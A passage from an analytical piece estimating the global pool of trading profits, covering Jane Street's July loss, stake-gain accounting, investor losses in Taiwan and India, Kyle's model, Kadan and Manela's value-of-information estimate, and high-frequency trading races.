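These figures suggest that Jane Street made $38.9bn in the second quarter, almost as much as in the whole of 2025. If it had made $40bn by the end of July, after losing $15bn that month, it must have made $55bn by the end of June, of which $16.1bn came in the first quarter. The estimate seems plausible despite its size, because it is 3.9 times the year-earlier figure, in line with the growth at Hudson River and Citadel Securities. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* also reports that revenue fell "about 25% from June". That may be a mistaken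 reference to the running total, which would have fallen by 27%, from $55bn to $40bn. Monthly revenue would have fallen by more than 100% if it went from a profit to a $15bn loss.

The weak point is the end date of the $40bn figure, which IBTimes UK gives as the end of July and Hedgeweek as mid-August. If Jane Street made $3bn in the first half of August, the second quarter was nearer $36bn. Jane Street needed to make $15bn in August and September to break even for the third quarter.

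Reporters disagree about what caused the loss. Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes all of it to exposure to Situational Awareness, the AI-focused hedge fund run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Doherty and colleagues attribute part of it to the fund and part to bets on Asian shares. IBTimes UK adds that most of these shares were not AI shares, and that Jane Street's usual hedges failed because prices fell gradually.

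Jane Street's $15bn loss more likely had several causes than one. Situational Awareness's portfolio fell by 67% in July, according to a letter to its investors, so Jane Street would have needed about $22bn in the fund at the end of June to lose $15bn from that stake alone. "Exposure" could also include shares that Jane Street owned directly and that fell when the fund had to sell the same ones. Even then, the Asian losses would need to be added.

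### Why gains on stakes don't count

Jane Street invested early in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. It gained as both rose in value, and choosing them may have taken good judgement. But a trading profit requires someone on the other side who does worse than the market. When a company issues new shares to an investor and then grows, the investor can gain from that growth without any trader losing. The fair comparison for such a stake is a broad set of similar young companies held for the same time, and many AI companies rose enormously in value in 2025 and 2026.

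Gains on stakes in private companies are also partly estimates. Suppose a firm owns 1% of a company valued at $100bn, and new investors then buy a few shares at a price that values the company at $300bn. The firm can raise the value of its stake from $1bn to $3bn and record $2bn of revenue without selling anything. It might get less if it tried to sell the whole stake.

Jane Street's investment in Situational Awareness also causes double counting. Jane Street's revenue includes its share of the fund's gains, but an estimate of all hedge fund gains already includes that share. Adding Jane Street's full revenue to the hedge fund total therefore counts it twice.

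The same stake can also inflate revenue in one period and depress it in the next. Jane Street said that July's fall left its stake in the fund flat for the year, according to Doherty and colleagues. If the stake fell by two-thirds and ended where it started, it must have tripled first. A stake worth $3bn in January, for example, would have reached about $9bn by June. First-half revenue would then include a $6bn gain and July's revenue a $6bn loss, even though the investment made nothing over the seven months.

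Jane Street's ordinary trading seems to have gone well. Turner Batty, a partner, wrote in an internal note that trading over short horizons "seems more profitable than ever". He has an interest in reassuring colleagues, but his claim fits with the fact that Hudson River was not expecting similar losses.

Citadel, the hedge fund firm, may have made a real trading profit from the same events. Situational Awareness had bought shares with borrowed money, and when their prices fell, its lenders demanded more cash. It hurriedly sold most of its shares to Citadel, which made it a noise trader in that sale, however well it understood AI. If the shares it sold were worth, say, $10bn and Citadel paid 10% less, Citadel gained $1bn at the expense of the fund's investors.

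### How much is trading profit, and how much is prediction

Neither Crisil's categories nor the firms' own results separate trading profit from other income, so any split, including the one for 2025 in the table below, is a guess. The middle column includes payment for providing liquidity, which belongs in the trading-profit pool, and leaves out income from loans, fees for designing contracts, and gains on long-term stakes. The last column shows the part of the middle column that firms earn by forecasting prices.

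| Business | Revenue | Trading profit | Part from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | $260.7bn | 30–60%, or $78–156bn | 5–15%, or $13–39bn |
| Market making | $30.2bn | 90–100%, or $27–30bn | 25–50%, or $8–15bn |
| Proprietary trading and investment | $84.3bn | 70–90%, or $59–76bn | 50–80%, or $42–67bn |
| Total | $375.2bn | $164–262bn | $63–121bn |

All percentages are shares of revenue. The low figure for proprietary trading is after deducting $25bn for investment gains and market return. That deduction is more than three times Jane Street's unexplained $7.5bn in the fourth quarter, but other firms also had such gains.

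Banks account for $78bn of the $98bn gap between the low and high totals for trading profit, because they earn so much from clients and it is unclear how much of that is payment for liquidity. They matter less to the estimate of profit from prediction, because the low and high guesses for them are both small.

Some of this income belongs in the pool but would be hard for even a superb forecaster to earn, because the customers need things that forecasting skill doesn't provide. The manufacturer in the currency example wants a bank that will still exist in five years, and the pension fund wants someone who can pay $200m today.

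### Commodity trading houses

Commodity trading houses buy oil, gas, metals and grain and sell them where or when the price is higher. Oliver Wyman's *The next generation of commodity trading* puts the industry's "trading value pool" at about $92bn in 2025, 10% less than in 2024 and 40% less than at its 2022 peak. Earlier editions of the report measure gross margin, which is roughly what the houses receive for goods minus what they pay for them and for direct costs such as freight.

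Comparing figures from different editions of Oliver Wyman's reports gives misleading trends. The consultancy first put the 2024 total at $95bn, according to Bloomberg's *Commodity Trading Profits of $95 Billion Set Baseline for Growth* (2025), but its later report of a 10% fall to $92bn implies a 2024 total of $102bn. The gap is larger for 2022. Oliver Wyman's *Commodity Trading's Most Profitable Year* reported that gross margins had passed $100bn for the first time, while the newest figures imply about $153bn. The consultancy has probably revised its data or widened what it counts.

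The consultancy McKinsey measures profit rather than gross margin. Its *At the threshold of a new era in commodity trading* estimates that the industry earned $69bn before interest and tax in 2025. A projection in its *How to capture the next S-curve in commodity trading* equates $115bn of such earnings with about $200bn of gross margin. At that ratio, $69bn of earnings corresponds to a gross margin of about $120bn, 30% more than Oliver Wyman's total.

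A commodity house's revenue can't be used to measure its trading profits, because revenue is the full price of the goods sold. Gunvor, an energy trading house, had revenue of $144bn in 2025, more than Crisil's total for all non-bank trading firms. Its gross profit was $1.63bn, or about $6 for each tonne it handled. Its net income was $104m, or $567m without exceptional items.

Much of the gross margin pays for moving and storing goods. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel today and buyers will commit to paying $74 for delivery in six months. A trading house can buy the oil, sell it forward at once and put it in a tank, locking in $4 a barrel wherever the price goes next. If storage and interest cost $3, it makes $1 for organising the operation. A house that rents the tank usually deducts the rent before stating its gross margin. One that owns the tank may report most of the $4, although part of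 that is a return on the money it spent building the tank.

Transport works similarly. A cargo of oil that costs $70 a barrel in Texas and sells for $73 in Rotterdam is profitable only for someone with a ship, a place to unload and enough credit to pay for the oil weeks before the buyer pays.

McKinsey's account of the industry suggests that forecasting alone isn't enough. Hedge funds had mixed results in 2025 and found it hard to compete with established houses in physical markets. Some have started buying physical assets. In McKinsey's survey of more than 150 commodity traders, roughly 80% named access to capital and sophistication among the most critical conditions for success.

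But physical assets also help with prediction. A commodity house that loads tankers in several ports learns about shortages before they appear in published statistics, and can trade on that knowledge. Short-term electricity trading relies even more on data. McKinsey reports that new firms trading this way in European power and gas sometimes increased their profits four- or fivefold in a year during the recent high volatility.

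If a quarter to a half of Oliver Wyman's $92bn is trading profit, which is again a guess, commodity houses would contribute $23bn to $46bn. Some of that may already be counted elsewhere. McKinsey discusses hedge funds, oil companies and utilities as part of the commodity trading industry, and the banks' $260.7bn probably includes their commodity desks.

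## Checking the total against the losers' losses

By Sharpe's arithmetic, what people lose by trading should add up to the same pool as what hedge funds and trading firms win. The losses are harder to find, because most losers publish no accounts, but in a few markets researchers could see every trader's results. Scaling those results up to the world takes a good deal of guesswork and gives an estimate of roughly $160bn to $590bn a year.

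### Who pays

Researchers have measured individual investors' losses better than those of any other losing group. Active funds also lose to other traders, though a fund that lags the market hasn't necessarily done so. If a fund trails by 1% and charges 0.7%, most of the shortfall went to its manager, and at most 0.3% went to brokers and better traders.

Companies pay when they hedge, like the manufacturer in the earlier currency example, and governments pay when they sell bonds to dealers for slightly less than the dealers can resell them for. Part of what a hedger gives up may be an ordinary reward for bearing risk. For example, a farmer might sell next summer's wheat for 2% less than the price he expects. If anyone could have earned that 2% by passively buying such contracts year after year, it isn't an excess return and doesn't belong in the pool.

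Central banks sometimes trade for policy reasons. If a central bank spends $10bn of its reserves to prop up its currency and the currency still falls by 5%, the bank loses $500m to the people who sold to it. It can also gain if the currency recovers, so central banks as a group may add very little to the pool.

Index funds are the least obvious payers. Pedersen, who objected to Sharpe's proof because passive investors have to trade too, tested what happens to a portfolio of American shares if its owner never trades. After ten years, it represents only about 60% of the market, according to Finans Danmark's *Dansk professor leverer nye argumenter til debatten om aktiv og passiv investering*.

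Pedersen estimates yearly turnover at 7.6% for American shares and nearly 20% for bonds, according to CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. According to LeCompte, in *Real-world Passive vs. Active*, a fund tracking the S&P 500 has to replace about 4% of its holdings a year, while one tracking the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, has to replace about 20%.

Traders know in advance when these trades will happen. Suppose an index will add a company at Friday's close. A trader buys the shares on Monday at $100 and sells them to index funds on Friday at $103, and the price then settles at $101. The funds have overpaid by $2 a share, which goes into the pool of trading profits. Their published results don't show this loss, because the index also adds the company at $103, so a fund can still match it perfectly.

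Index funds probably lose modest sums by trading. If they hold $20tn of shares, replace 7.6% of them a year and trade at prices 0.5% to 1% worse than they could have had, they lose $8bn to $15bn a year.

### Taiwan's complete records

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) draws on the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan, which made it possible to compare the shares individuals bought with those they sold. If someone sells a share that then rises by 3% and buys another that rises by 1%, their account shows a gain, but the switch has cost them 2 percentage points.

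From 1995 to 1999, trading lowered individual investors' returns in Taiwan by 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points. The individuals' losses were equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP, or 2.8% of personal income. UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market* puts them at $32bn. This must be the five-year total, because losing $32bn in a single year would imply a GDP of about $1.5tn, several times Taiwan's actual GDP. The losses therefore averaged about $6.4bn a year.

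Only about a quarter of this went to better traders. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) restates the losses as 2.3% of the stock market's value each year. Of this, 0.6 percentage points were gross trading losses, meaning that the shares individuals bought did worse than the ones they sold. The other 1.7 points were commissions, transaction taxes and losses from moving money in and out of the market at the wrong times. Other traders can also profit from mistimed moves, but commissions go to brokers and taxes go to the state.

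The institutions' gain supports the smaller figure. If 3.8% of individuals' holdings equaled 2.3% of the market, individuals owned about 61% of the market and institutions 39%. A gain of 1.5% on that 39% comes to 0.6% of the market, the same as the individuals' gross trading loss. The inputs are rounded and the two measures may treat costs differently, so the match is probably partly coincidence, but the winners clearly received far less than 2.3% of the market.

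Barber and colleagues trace nearly all of the losses to aggressive orders, which trade immediately at the best available price instead of waiting for someone to accept a better one. The losses therefore probably include payment for liquidity as well as money lost to better-informed traders.

### India's derivatives market

Newer evidence comes from India's derivatives market, where the accounting is simpler. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index. One side gains what the other loses, so there is no general rise in the market to subtract.

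Patankar and Rath, two officials at India's securities regulator, SEBI, used exchange records to add up the results of every trader in share and index derivatives in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (2026). Their figures below are before transaction costs and leave out positions that were still open.

| Group | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
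|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −₹979bn | −₹722bn |
| Proprietary trading firms | +₹460bn | +₹445bn |
| Foreign investors | +₹311bn | +₹139bn |
| Companies, trusts and others | +₹104bn | +₹81bn |
| Mutual funds | +₹56bn | +₹26bn |
| Partnerships | +₹47bn | +₹30bn |
| Other domestic institutions | +₹1bn | +₹2bn |

Each column adds up to zero, apart from rounding. Individuals lost about $7.5bn in the second year, at roughly ₹97 to the dollar. (That rate assumes a pound is worth $1.35 and uses the conversion of ₹117,000 to £894 from Bulusu (2026), *Nearly 9 out of 10 retail equity derivatives traders lose money*.) Proprietary firms, some foreign-owned, made about $4.6bn. The ten firms with the highest turnover earned three-quarters of that.

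The study's headline figure is larger, at ₹917bn of net losses for individuals in the year to March 2026, but it includes about ₹250bn of transaction costs and covers only the clients of 15 brokers, who make up about 90% of individual traders. Multiplying both numbers by 1.11, as Patankar and Rath suggest for the losses, gives a net loss of about ₹1,018bn and costs of ₹278bn. Without the costs, the loss is ₹740bn, close to the ₹722bn from the exchanges' records. Treating the scaled-up net loss as the winners' profit would overstate that profit by about 40%.

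The ₹722bn is still net of the profits of individuals who won. About 12% of the traders in the brokers' sample made money, ₹122,000 each on average, or roughly ₹118bn in total after costs. Their profits belong in the pool too, although many of these traders were probably just lucky.

But some of the institutions' gains aren't trading profits. Mutual funds made all their gain in the first year from futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. A fund that owns shares can sell futures against them, and when prices fall it makes money on the futures and loses it on the shares. Patankar and Rath also think foreign investors mostly use derivatives for hedging and longer-term positions, because these investors account for only 7% of turnover but a quarter to a third of open contracts. Foreign investors' profit on derivatives may have a matching loss, or an extra gain, outside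 the data.

The pool in this market shrank by a quarter in a year. From November 2024, SEBI limited the number of contracts that expire weekly and raised the minimum contract size, and the government had just increased the tax on these trades. About 4.6 million people who had traded in the first year didn't trade in the second, and far fewer newcomers replaced them than before. Patankar and Rath don't say that the rules caused this, since participation had begun to fall earlier. Foreign investors' profits fell by 55%, while proprietary firms' profits fell by only 3%.

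Regulators elsewhere mostly publish the share of customers who lose, a poor guide to how much they lose. Patankar and Rath collect several such figures. In Australia, 68% of individuals who traded contracts for difference (bets with a broker on a price change) lost money in the 2024 financial year, compared with 87.7% of India's derivatives traders two years later. The percentages are fairly close, but the Australians lost A$458m, a small fraction of the Indian total.

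### Applying Taiwan's losses to the world

Applying the Taiwanese study's 2.2% to world output of about $115tn a year would mean that traders win $2.5tn a year from individuals. Hedge funds' entire gain before fees in 2025 was about $736bn, less than a third of that. Stockopedia's *Bezzled by Their Blind Spot* uses the same study for a milder version, "a bit of hopeful extrapolation", and offers a rule-of-thumb loss of $160bn for American investors in 2010.

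The first correction removes taxes, commissions and timing losses. In Taiwan, gross trading losses were 0.6 of the 2.3 points, or 26%. Applying that share lowers the world figure to about $660bn.

That is still too high, because Taiwanese individuals traded unusually heavily. If commissions and taxes took 1.5% of the market's value each year, and buying a share and later selling it cost 0.6% of its price, individuals must have bought and sold shares worth two and a half times the market every year. On the New York Stock Exchange, individuals account for less than 2% of trading volume, according to research that Kadan and Manela cite, although American brokers send most small investors' orders elsewhere.

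In some markets, individuals may not lose money before costs. Kadan and Manela describe a 2008 study in which American shares that individuals had bought heavily beat the market over the following month. But in a later study, the shares that users of the trading app Robinhood bought most intensely on a given day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 days. Neither result comes with a national total for individuals' gains or losses.

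The Taiwanese records are also more than 25 years old, and it is hard to say which way their age biases the estimate. Many people who would once have picked shares now own index funds, but others trade options on their phones, which few people could do in 1999.

The ratio for India is lower. The ₹722bn loss was about 0.2% of India's output, assuming output of ₹350tn, and the same share of world output is about $240bn. Including Indians' losses on ordinary shares would raise the ratio. But India's derivatives market is one of the largest in the world by trading volume, and individuals are unusually active in it, so most countries' losses on derivatives are probably smaller relative to output.

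### French's 0.67%

Kenneth French, a finance professor at Dartmouth, found in *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008) that from 1980 to 2006, investors spent an average of 0.67% of the American stock market's value each year trying to beat the market.

French started with the total cost of investing in American shares. CXO Advisory lists its four parts as the fees and expenses of mutual funds and similar funds, the fees that institutions pay their managers, hedge fund fees, and everyone's trading costs. French then subtracted his estimate of what the same investors would have paid if they had all held the market passively. Tuck School of Business' *Pay to Play* reports that the difference stayed very steady over the period. The average cost of mutual funds did fall, from 2.08% of assets in 1980 to 0.95% in 2006, as CBS News reports, but mostly because investors moved to passive funds.

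The 0.67% is out of date. Kadan and Manela rebuilt French's series, extended it to 2024, and found an average of 0.46% for 2007–2024. In 2024 investors paid about 0.32% and would have paid about 0.06% if they had invested passively, so active investing cost them 0.26%. That was still $135bn, because the market had grown to about $52tn. Brokers no longer publish how much of their revenue comes from American shares, so the 0.26% could be between 0.23% and 0.29%, depending on the share of revenue assumed.

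If the world's listed shares are worth about $140tn, French's original percentage gives $940bn a year and the updated one about $360bn, but neither figure is an estimate of the trading-profit pool.

French's method measures what investors spend trying to beat the market, and the trading profits could be larger or smaller than that. Suppose two investors each pay a manager $200,000, and one manager wins $1m from the other before fees. The method gives $400,000, the total fees, but the pool is $1m. If both managers had matched the market, the method would still give $400,000, but the pool would be zero.

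Some of the spending overlaps with the pool, because trading costs include market makers' gains and successful hedge funds take their fees out of their trading gains. In 2024, mutual fund fees, hedge fund fees and trading costs each made up roughly a third of investors' total costs. But most mutual fund fees would be the same if the managers had no skill, and Kadan and Manela's own estimate of informed traders' profits, based on order data, is far below the total fees.

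### A range from the paying side

The estimate for individuals in the table below ranges from half of India's ratio to about half of Taiwan's, after removing taxes, commissions and timing losses. The other rows are based on much less evidence.

| Payer | Assumption | Yearly loss to other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.1–0.3% of world output of $115tn | $115–345bn |
| Active funds | 0–0.3% of $25tn in assets, before fees | $0–75bn |
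| Companies and governments | Roughly half or more of what banks earn from trading | $40–100bn |
| Central banks | Guess | $0–30bn |
| Index funds | 4–20% of $20tn traded, at prices 0.5–1% worse | $4–40bn |
| Total | | $159–590bn |

The low estimate of active funds' losses is zero because institutions as a group profited in Taiwan, as did mutual funds in India's derivatives market. Individuals' losses make up 72% of the low total and 58% of the high one, so both totals depend heavily on data from two countries where individuals trade far more than usual. If individuals' losses worldwide were 0.05% of output, the low total would fall to about $100bn.

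Nobody has added up what companies and governments lose by hedging, so their row is based on the earlier guess that banks make $78bn to $156bn of trading profit, part of which comes from hedge funds and other investors. If that guess is wrong, both the winners' side and the losers' side will be wrong, so the row isn't an independent check.

Some of the individuals' losses may also be fair payment for risk. An option buyer pays the seller to take on the risk of a large price move, and passively selling options might earn a positive return over many years. The Indian totals don't separate that return from profits due to skill, which makes the loss to better traders look larger than it was.

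But the table leaves out professional traders who lose to other professionals, which lowers its total. The worst-performing tenth of the hedge funds in HFR's main index lost 11.3% in 2025. If they held a tenth of the industry's capital, that was about $55bn, and the shortfall was larger compared with what the money would have earned in cash or index funds. Some of the money they lost probably went to other traders.

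## Measuring informed profits from prices and orders

Estimates from prices and orders alone suggest that informed traders in the world's listed shares make roughly $56bn a year. This is much less than the estimate based on what losing traders lose, partly because it covers only shares and tries to measure only profit from information. The method starts from a model of how much a trader can earn before their own orders reveal what they know.

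### Kyle's model

The economist Albert Kyle built that model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In its simplest version, there is one share and one round of trading:

1. An informed trader learns exactly what the share is worth and orders some number of shares.
2. Noise traders send their orders at the same time. Their net order is random.
3. Market makers see only the total of all the orders. They set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total, and trade with everyone at that price.

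Competition keeps the market makers' average profit at zero. They can't tell who sent which order, so a large total of buy orders may mean good news or nothing. They raise the price only part of the way to the level that good news would justify.

Let p₀ be the value everyone expects before trading, v the true value, x the informed trader's order and u the noise traders' net order. The price is then

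p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where λ is the price impact, the number of dollars by which each extra share ordered moves the price. Noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects to make (v − p₀ − λx) × x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ, which means trading until their own order has moved the price halfway to the true value.

The market makers know that the informed trader will do this and choose λ accordingly. If σv is the uncertainty about the share's value and σu is the typical size of the noise traders' net order (both are standard deviations), then

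λ = σv ÷ 2σu, and the informed trader's expected profit is σvσu ÷ 2.

Suppose that people expect a share to be worth $50, that σv is $2 and that σu is 1 million shares. Price impact is then $1 per million shares. The informed trader learns that the share is really worth $52 and considers how many to buy.

| Order | Expected price | Profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | $50.50 | $1.50 | $0.75m |
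| 1 million | $51.00 | $1.00 | $1.00m |
| 1.5 million | $51.50 | $0.50 | $0.75m |
| 2 million | $52.00 | $0 | $0 |

The best order is 1 million shares, for a profit of $1m. If the share were worth $54, the trader would buy 2 million and expect to make $4m, and if it were worth $50, the trader would have nothing to gain. The average profit over all possible values is $1m, which matches the formula.

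The profit also depends on what the noise traders do. If they sell 1 million shares while the informed trader buys 1 million, the orders net to zero, the price stays at $50, and the informed trader makes $2m. If they also buy 1 million, the price goes to $52 and the informed trader makes nothing. On average the noise traders lose $1m, which is what the informed trader gains.

This trader already knows the share's value perfectly, so better forecasting could not raise the average profit above $1m. More noise trading would raise the profit in proportion, because it hides the informed trader's orders. With twice as much noise trading, the trader could order twice as many shares at the same prices and make $2m. In a small company's shares, where σu might be 10,000 shares, the same knowledge would earn $10,000.

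When trading continues all day in Kyle's model, the informed trader can spread the order over the day, and the expected profit doubles to σvσu, or $2m in the example. By the end of the day, the price reflects everything the trader knew, whereas a single round of trading brings only half of that information into the price.

Kyle assumes that market makers know how well informed the trader is. If the trader in the single-round example could suddenly foresee price moves twice as large, and market makers left λ at $1 per million shares, the expected profit would rise from $1m to $4m. It would fall to $2m once the market makers noticed and doubled λ.

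### Estimating the profit from variance and price impact

Kyle's formula is hard to use on a real market because nobody can observe σu. Orders don't come labelled as informed or uninformed. Kadan and Manela (2025), in *Liquidity and the strategic value of information*, get around this by rearranging the formula for all-day trading. Price impact in that version is λ = σv ÷ σu, so σu = σv ÷ λ, and the profit becomes

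σvσu = σv² ÷ λ.

This is the variance of the share's value divided by price impact, and researchers can estimate both from trading records. In the example, λ is now $2 per million shares, and dividing $2² by λ gives $2m, the same profit as before.

Real markets have many informed traders, each of whom knows only part of the truth. Kadan and Manela show that their combined profit is still between 0.92 and 1 times the same ratio, as long as what they know isn't too similar. In a 2021 draft, Kadan and Manela put the average at $11,500 a day for each American stock, or $2.9m a year, using data from September 2003 to December 2020.

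Information was worth more when markets were in trouble. Nine of the ten most valuable days in the draft's data fell in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Prices moved so much that knowing the next day's price would have been very profitable, even though trading had become more expensive.

Information about large companies was also worth more than information about small ones. A trader who discovers something about a small company can't buy many of its shares without moving the price. This limits the profit, even though fewer analysts study small companies and there should be more left to discover.

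### Adding up the noise traders' losses

In *The Value of Information*, Kadan and Manela replace this approximation with a formula that requires fewer assumptions about how prices form. They measure what noise traders lose. A noise trader who buys just as the price rises pays more than the price a moment earlier, and one who sells as it falls receives less. If market makers only break even, informed traders gain everything that noise traders lose.

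The calculation multiplies each minute's price change by that minute's net order, which is the number of shares bought minus the number sold by the traders who started each trade. Suppose that in the first minute net buying is 20,000 shares and the price rises by 1 cent, which gives $200. In the second, net selling is 10,000 shares and the price falls by 2 cents, which gives another $200. In the third, net buying is 5,000 shares but the price falls by 1 cent, which gives −$50. The total is $350. The expected total is the covariation of prices and orders.

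The net orders include informed trades, but Kadan and Manela argue that this doesn't matter for the measurement, because informed traders spread their orders out to avoid moving the price. In a trading day of 390 minutes, an informed trader who buys 1 million shares evenly buys about 2,600 a minute. If noise traders' net order is typically 1 million shares over the day, it is typically about 51,000 in any one minute, because much of their buying and selling cancels out by the end of the day. With price impact at $2 per million shares, the informed trader's orders add only about $5,000 to a measured total of $2m.

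Kadan and Manela applied this to 8,300 American common stocks from 11 September 2003 to the end of 2024. Their data include off-exchange trades, such as those that brokers send to market makers. They left out shares priced below $5 and used a standard algorithm to work out whether a buyer or a seller had started each trade. Two other algorithms gave similar results.

Learning a stock's closing price the evening before, every trading day for a year, would have been worth an average of $3.5m in 2024 dollars, or $13,700 a day. The median was much lower, at about $1m a year, while the figure for Tesla was roughly ten times the average. The total across all the stocks was 0.04% of their market value each year.

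The estimate rises when a measure of information should. It more than triples on days when a company announces earnings, and it is higher when investors search Google for more information about shares.

The 0.04% estimate depends on the assumptions that market makers earn nothing on average and that informed traders trade smoothly. Kadan and Manela argue that if either assumption is wrong, informed traders make less than 0.04%. Market makers clearly earn something, so some of the 0.04% is probably payment for liquidity.

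### The gap between fees and profits

French estimates that investors spend 0.67% of the market's value each year trying to beat it, about 17 times 0.04%. Kadan and Manela call this a puzzle. If investors chose managers sensibly, they wouldn't pay more for information than anyone could earn from it.

The gap is smaller when both figures cover the same years. Over the period that Kadan and Manela studied, their updated version of French's figure averages 0.50%, about 12 times the value of information. In 2024 it was 0.26%, or six to seven times the value of information. French's figure also includes trading costs, so the gap between informed profits and managers' fees alone is even smaller.

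Kadan and Manela consider many other explanations and find that most either fail to close the gap or make it wider.

| Possible explanation | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Managers also provide diversification, safekeeping and convenience | Index funds provide these too, and French counts only the extra cost of active investing |
| Managers could trade only when information is most valuable | On earnings days the yearly rate rises to 0.14%, but those are only about 1% of days |
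| Small investors get better prices than the quoted ones | The data already contain the prices they actually paid |
| Information about one company helps in trading others | Adding up noise traders' losses across all stocks already includes these profits |
| Market makers keep some of the noise traders' losses | This leaves less for informed traders |
| Informed traders dislike risk | They would then pay even less for information |
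| Informed profits are highest in bad times, when money is most useful | This could raise the value to about 0.08% at most |
| Some investors make systematic mistakes | This could explain the gap, but nobody has measured the total |

The last explanation comes from the investment writer Jack Treynor, who in 1971 described people trading on news that they wrongly think the market has missed. Such people may repeatedly buy the wrong shares, and so lose more than the cost of moving the price. Kadan and Manela's calculation doesn't include this extra loss.

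Records from Taiwan suggest it can be large. Individuals there had gross trading losses of 0.6% of the market's value a year, 15 times the American value of information. Kadan and Manela also cite a 2025 study of well-off customers of a French broker. Those who traded without advice earned 4.7% a year less than they should have for the risk they took.

Another, simpler explanation is that investors may pay too much, so the gap isn't strong evidence that 0.04% is too low.

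### Profits earned over months

A better reason to think the figure is too low is that some informed traders profit slowly. A hedge fund may spend weeks buying a stock and then wait a year for the price to rise, but Kadan and Manela add up price changes over single minutes.

In theory, this doesn't matter. Suppose the fund knows that a $50 share is worth $60. As it buys, its orders push the price up a little, and noise traders who buy or sell in the meantime lose a little on each trade. In Kyle's model, those small losses add up to the fund's whole profit, however long the fund takes to earn it, because market makers always set the best price they can from the orders they see. A year of one-minute losses would therefore include profits that take a year to earn.

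Systematic mistakes break this link. Suppose small investors become excited about a company and buy 10 million of its shares over a month at about $50. A hedge fund that thinks the shares are worth $40 sells them as many as they want, so the price hardly moves. The calculation multiplies price changes by orders, so with almost no price changes it gives a loss close to zero. Six months later the price falls to $40. The fund has gained $100m, or avoided losing it, at the small investors' expense, and the estimate includes hardly any of it.

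In Kyle's model, this can't happen regularly, because noise traders are as likely to buy before a rise as before a fall. Real investors may be more likely to buy before a fall.

Kadan and Manela's checks suggest that their estimate is better at detecting quick profits than slow ones. They compared it with an index of informed trading that other researchers had built from the trades of people later known to have been well informed. The estimate matched the index almost twice as strongly for impatient informed traders as for patient ones. Kadan and Manela take this as evidence that they are measuring the value of short-lived information.

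They also tried longer intervals, but the estimate rose only slightly, even when they measured prices every 30 minutes. This supports their choice of one minute, but half an hour is still far shorter than the months a hedge fund might wait for the price to change.

So 0.04% may be too high an estimate of profits from short-lived information, since it includes some of the market makers' income. It may also be too low an estimate of all informed profits, since it leaves out much of what patient traders gain from other people's mistakes. The size of the second error is unknown, but it could easily be larger than the first.

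### The value of information in dollars

Turning the percentage into dollars requires a market value. The American market was worth about $52tn on average in 2024, going by Kadan and Manela's figures, and share prices have risen since. The table uses assumed values of $65tn for the American market now and, as before, $140tn for the world.

| Market | Value | 0.04% a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | $52tn | $21bn |
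| United States, now | $65tn | $26bn |
| World, now | $140tn | $56bn |

Rounding alone means the world figure could be anywhere from $49bn to $63bn, because anything from 0.035% to 0.045% rounds to 0.04%.

The average per stock provides a rough check on the American figures. Kadan and Manela's data cover about 2,700 stocks on a typical day. At $3.5m each, the total is $9.4bn a year, less than half of the $21bn for 2024. But $9.4bn is an average over 21 years, and the market was much smaller for most of that time than it is now. The average stock in the data was worth about $10bn, so all 2,700 were worth about $27tn, and $9.4bn is 0.035% of that.

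The world figure is less reliable than the American one because it applies an American percentage to every other country. Informed traders have more noise trading to profit from in markets where individuals trade heavily, but trading costs more in many smaller markets, which makes information harder to use.

The $56bn also leaves out bonds, currencies, commodities and derivatives. An informed trader who expects a share to rise can buy options on it instead, and would then make a profit that doesn't appear in records of share trading. (Some of it may appear indirectly, if the option seller buys the share to hedge.)

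The $56bn figure measures the value of information that traders had at the time. A much better forecaster could win more than that by foreseeing larger price changes.

### Races between fast firms

Some traders profit from information that everyone has. When the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, the quoted prices of many related assets around the world are out of date. A fund that tracks the same shares might now be worth $100.05 while a market maker is still offering it at $100.02. Fast firms race to buy it at the old price, and the market maker races to cancel the offer. In this kind of latency arbitrage, the winner needs to be only a few millionths of a second faster than the others.

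In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) estimate that high-frequency trading races are worth about $5bn a year in the world's share markets. Earlier researchers struggled to measure the total because ordinary market data show only the winner's trade. Aquilina and colleagues used the messages that traders send to the exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or to cancel orders.

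Britain's financial regulator obtained these messages from the London Stock Exchange for all the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover 43 trading days from August to October 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for anyone to have been reacting to the first one.

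On average, there were 537 races a day, about one a minute, in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won more than 80% of them.

The researchers compared the price in each race with the market price shortly afterwards and found an average profit of only about £2. About a fifth of races lost money. But there were so many races that total profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 for every £1m of shares traded.

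Daily race profits rose almost in proportion to trading volume, which alone explained 81% of their day-to-day variation. Adding the size of price moves raised this only to 83%. The estimate of the world total is therefore the 0.42 basis points of race profits multiplied by the value of trading on exchanges worldwide.

For 2018, this gives $4.8bn, which implies about $114tn of trading. Stricter and looser definitions of a race give a range of $2.3bn to $8.4bn. The estimate rises to about $7bn for 2020 because the pandemic increased trading and caused larger price moves.

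The weakest step is applying one British rate to the whole world. American exchanges account for nearly 60% of the $4.8bn, and in America the same share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. A price change on one of them can start races on all the others, which could make the true rate higher. The trading data also leave out private electronic venues, even though races can happen there, and include some opening and closing auctions, which can't have races.

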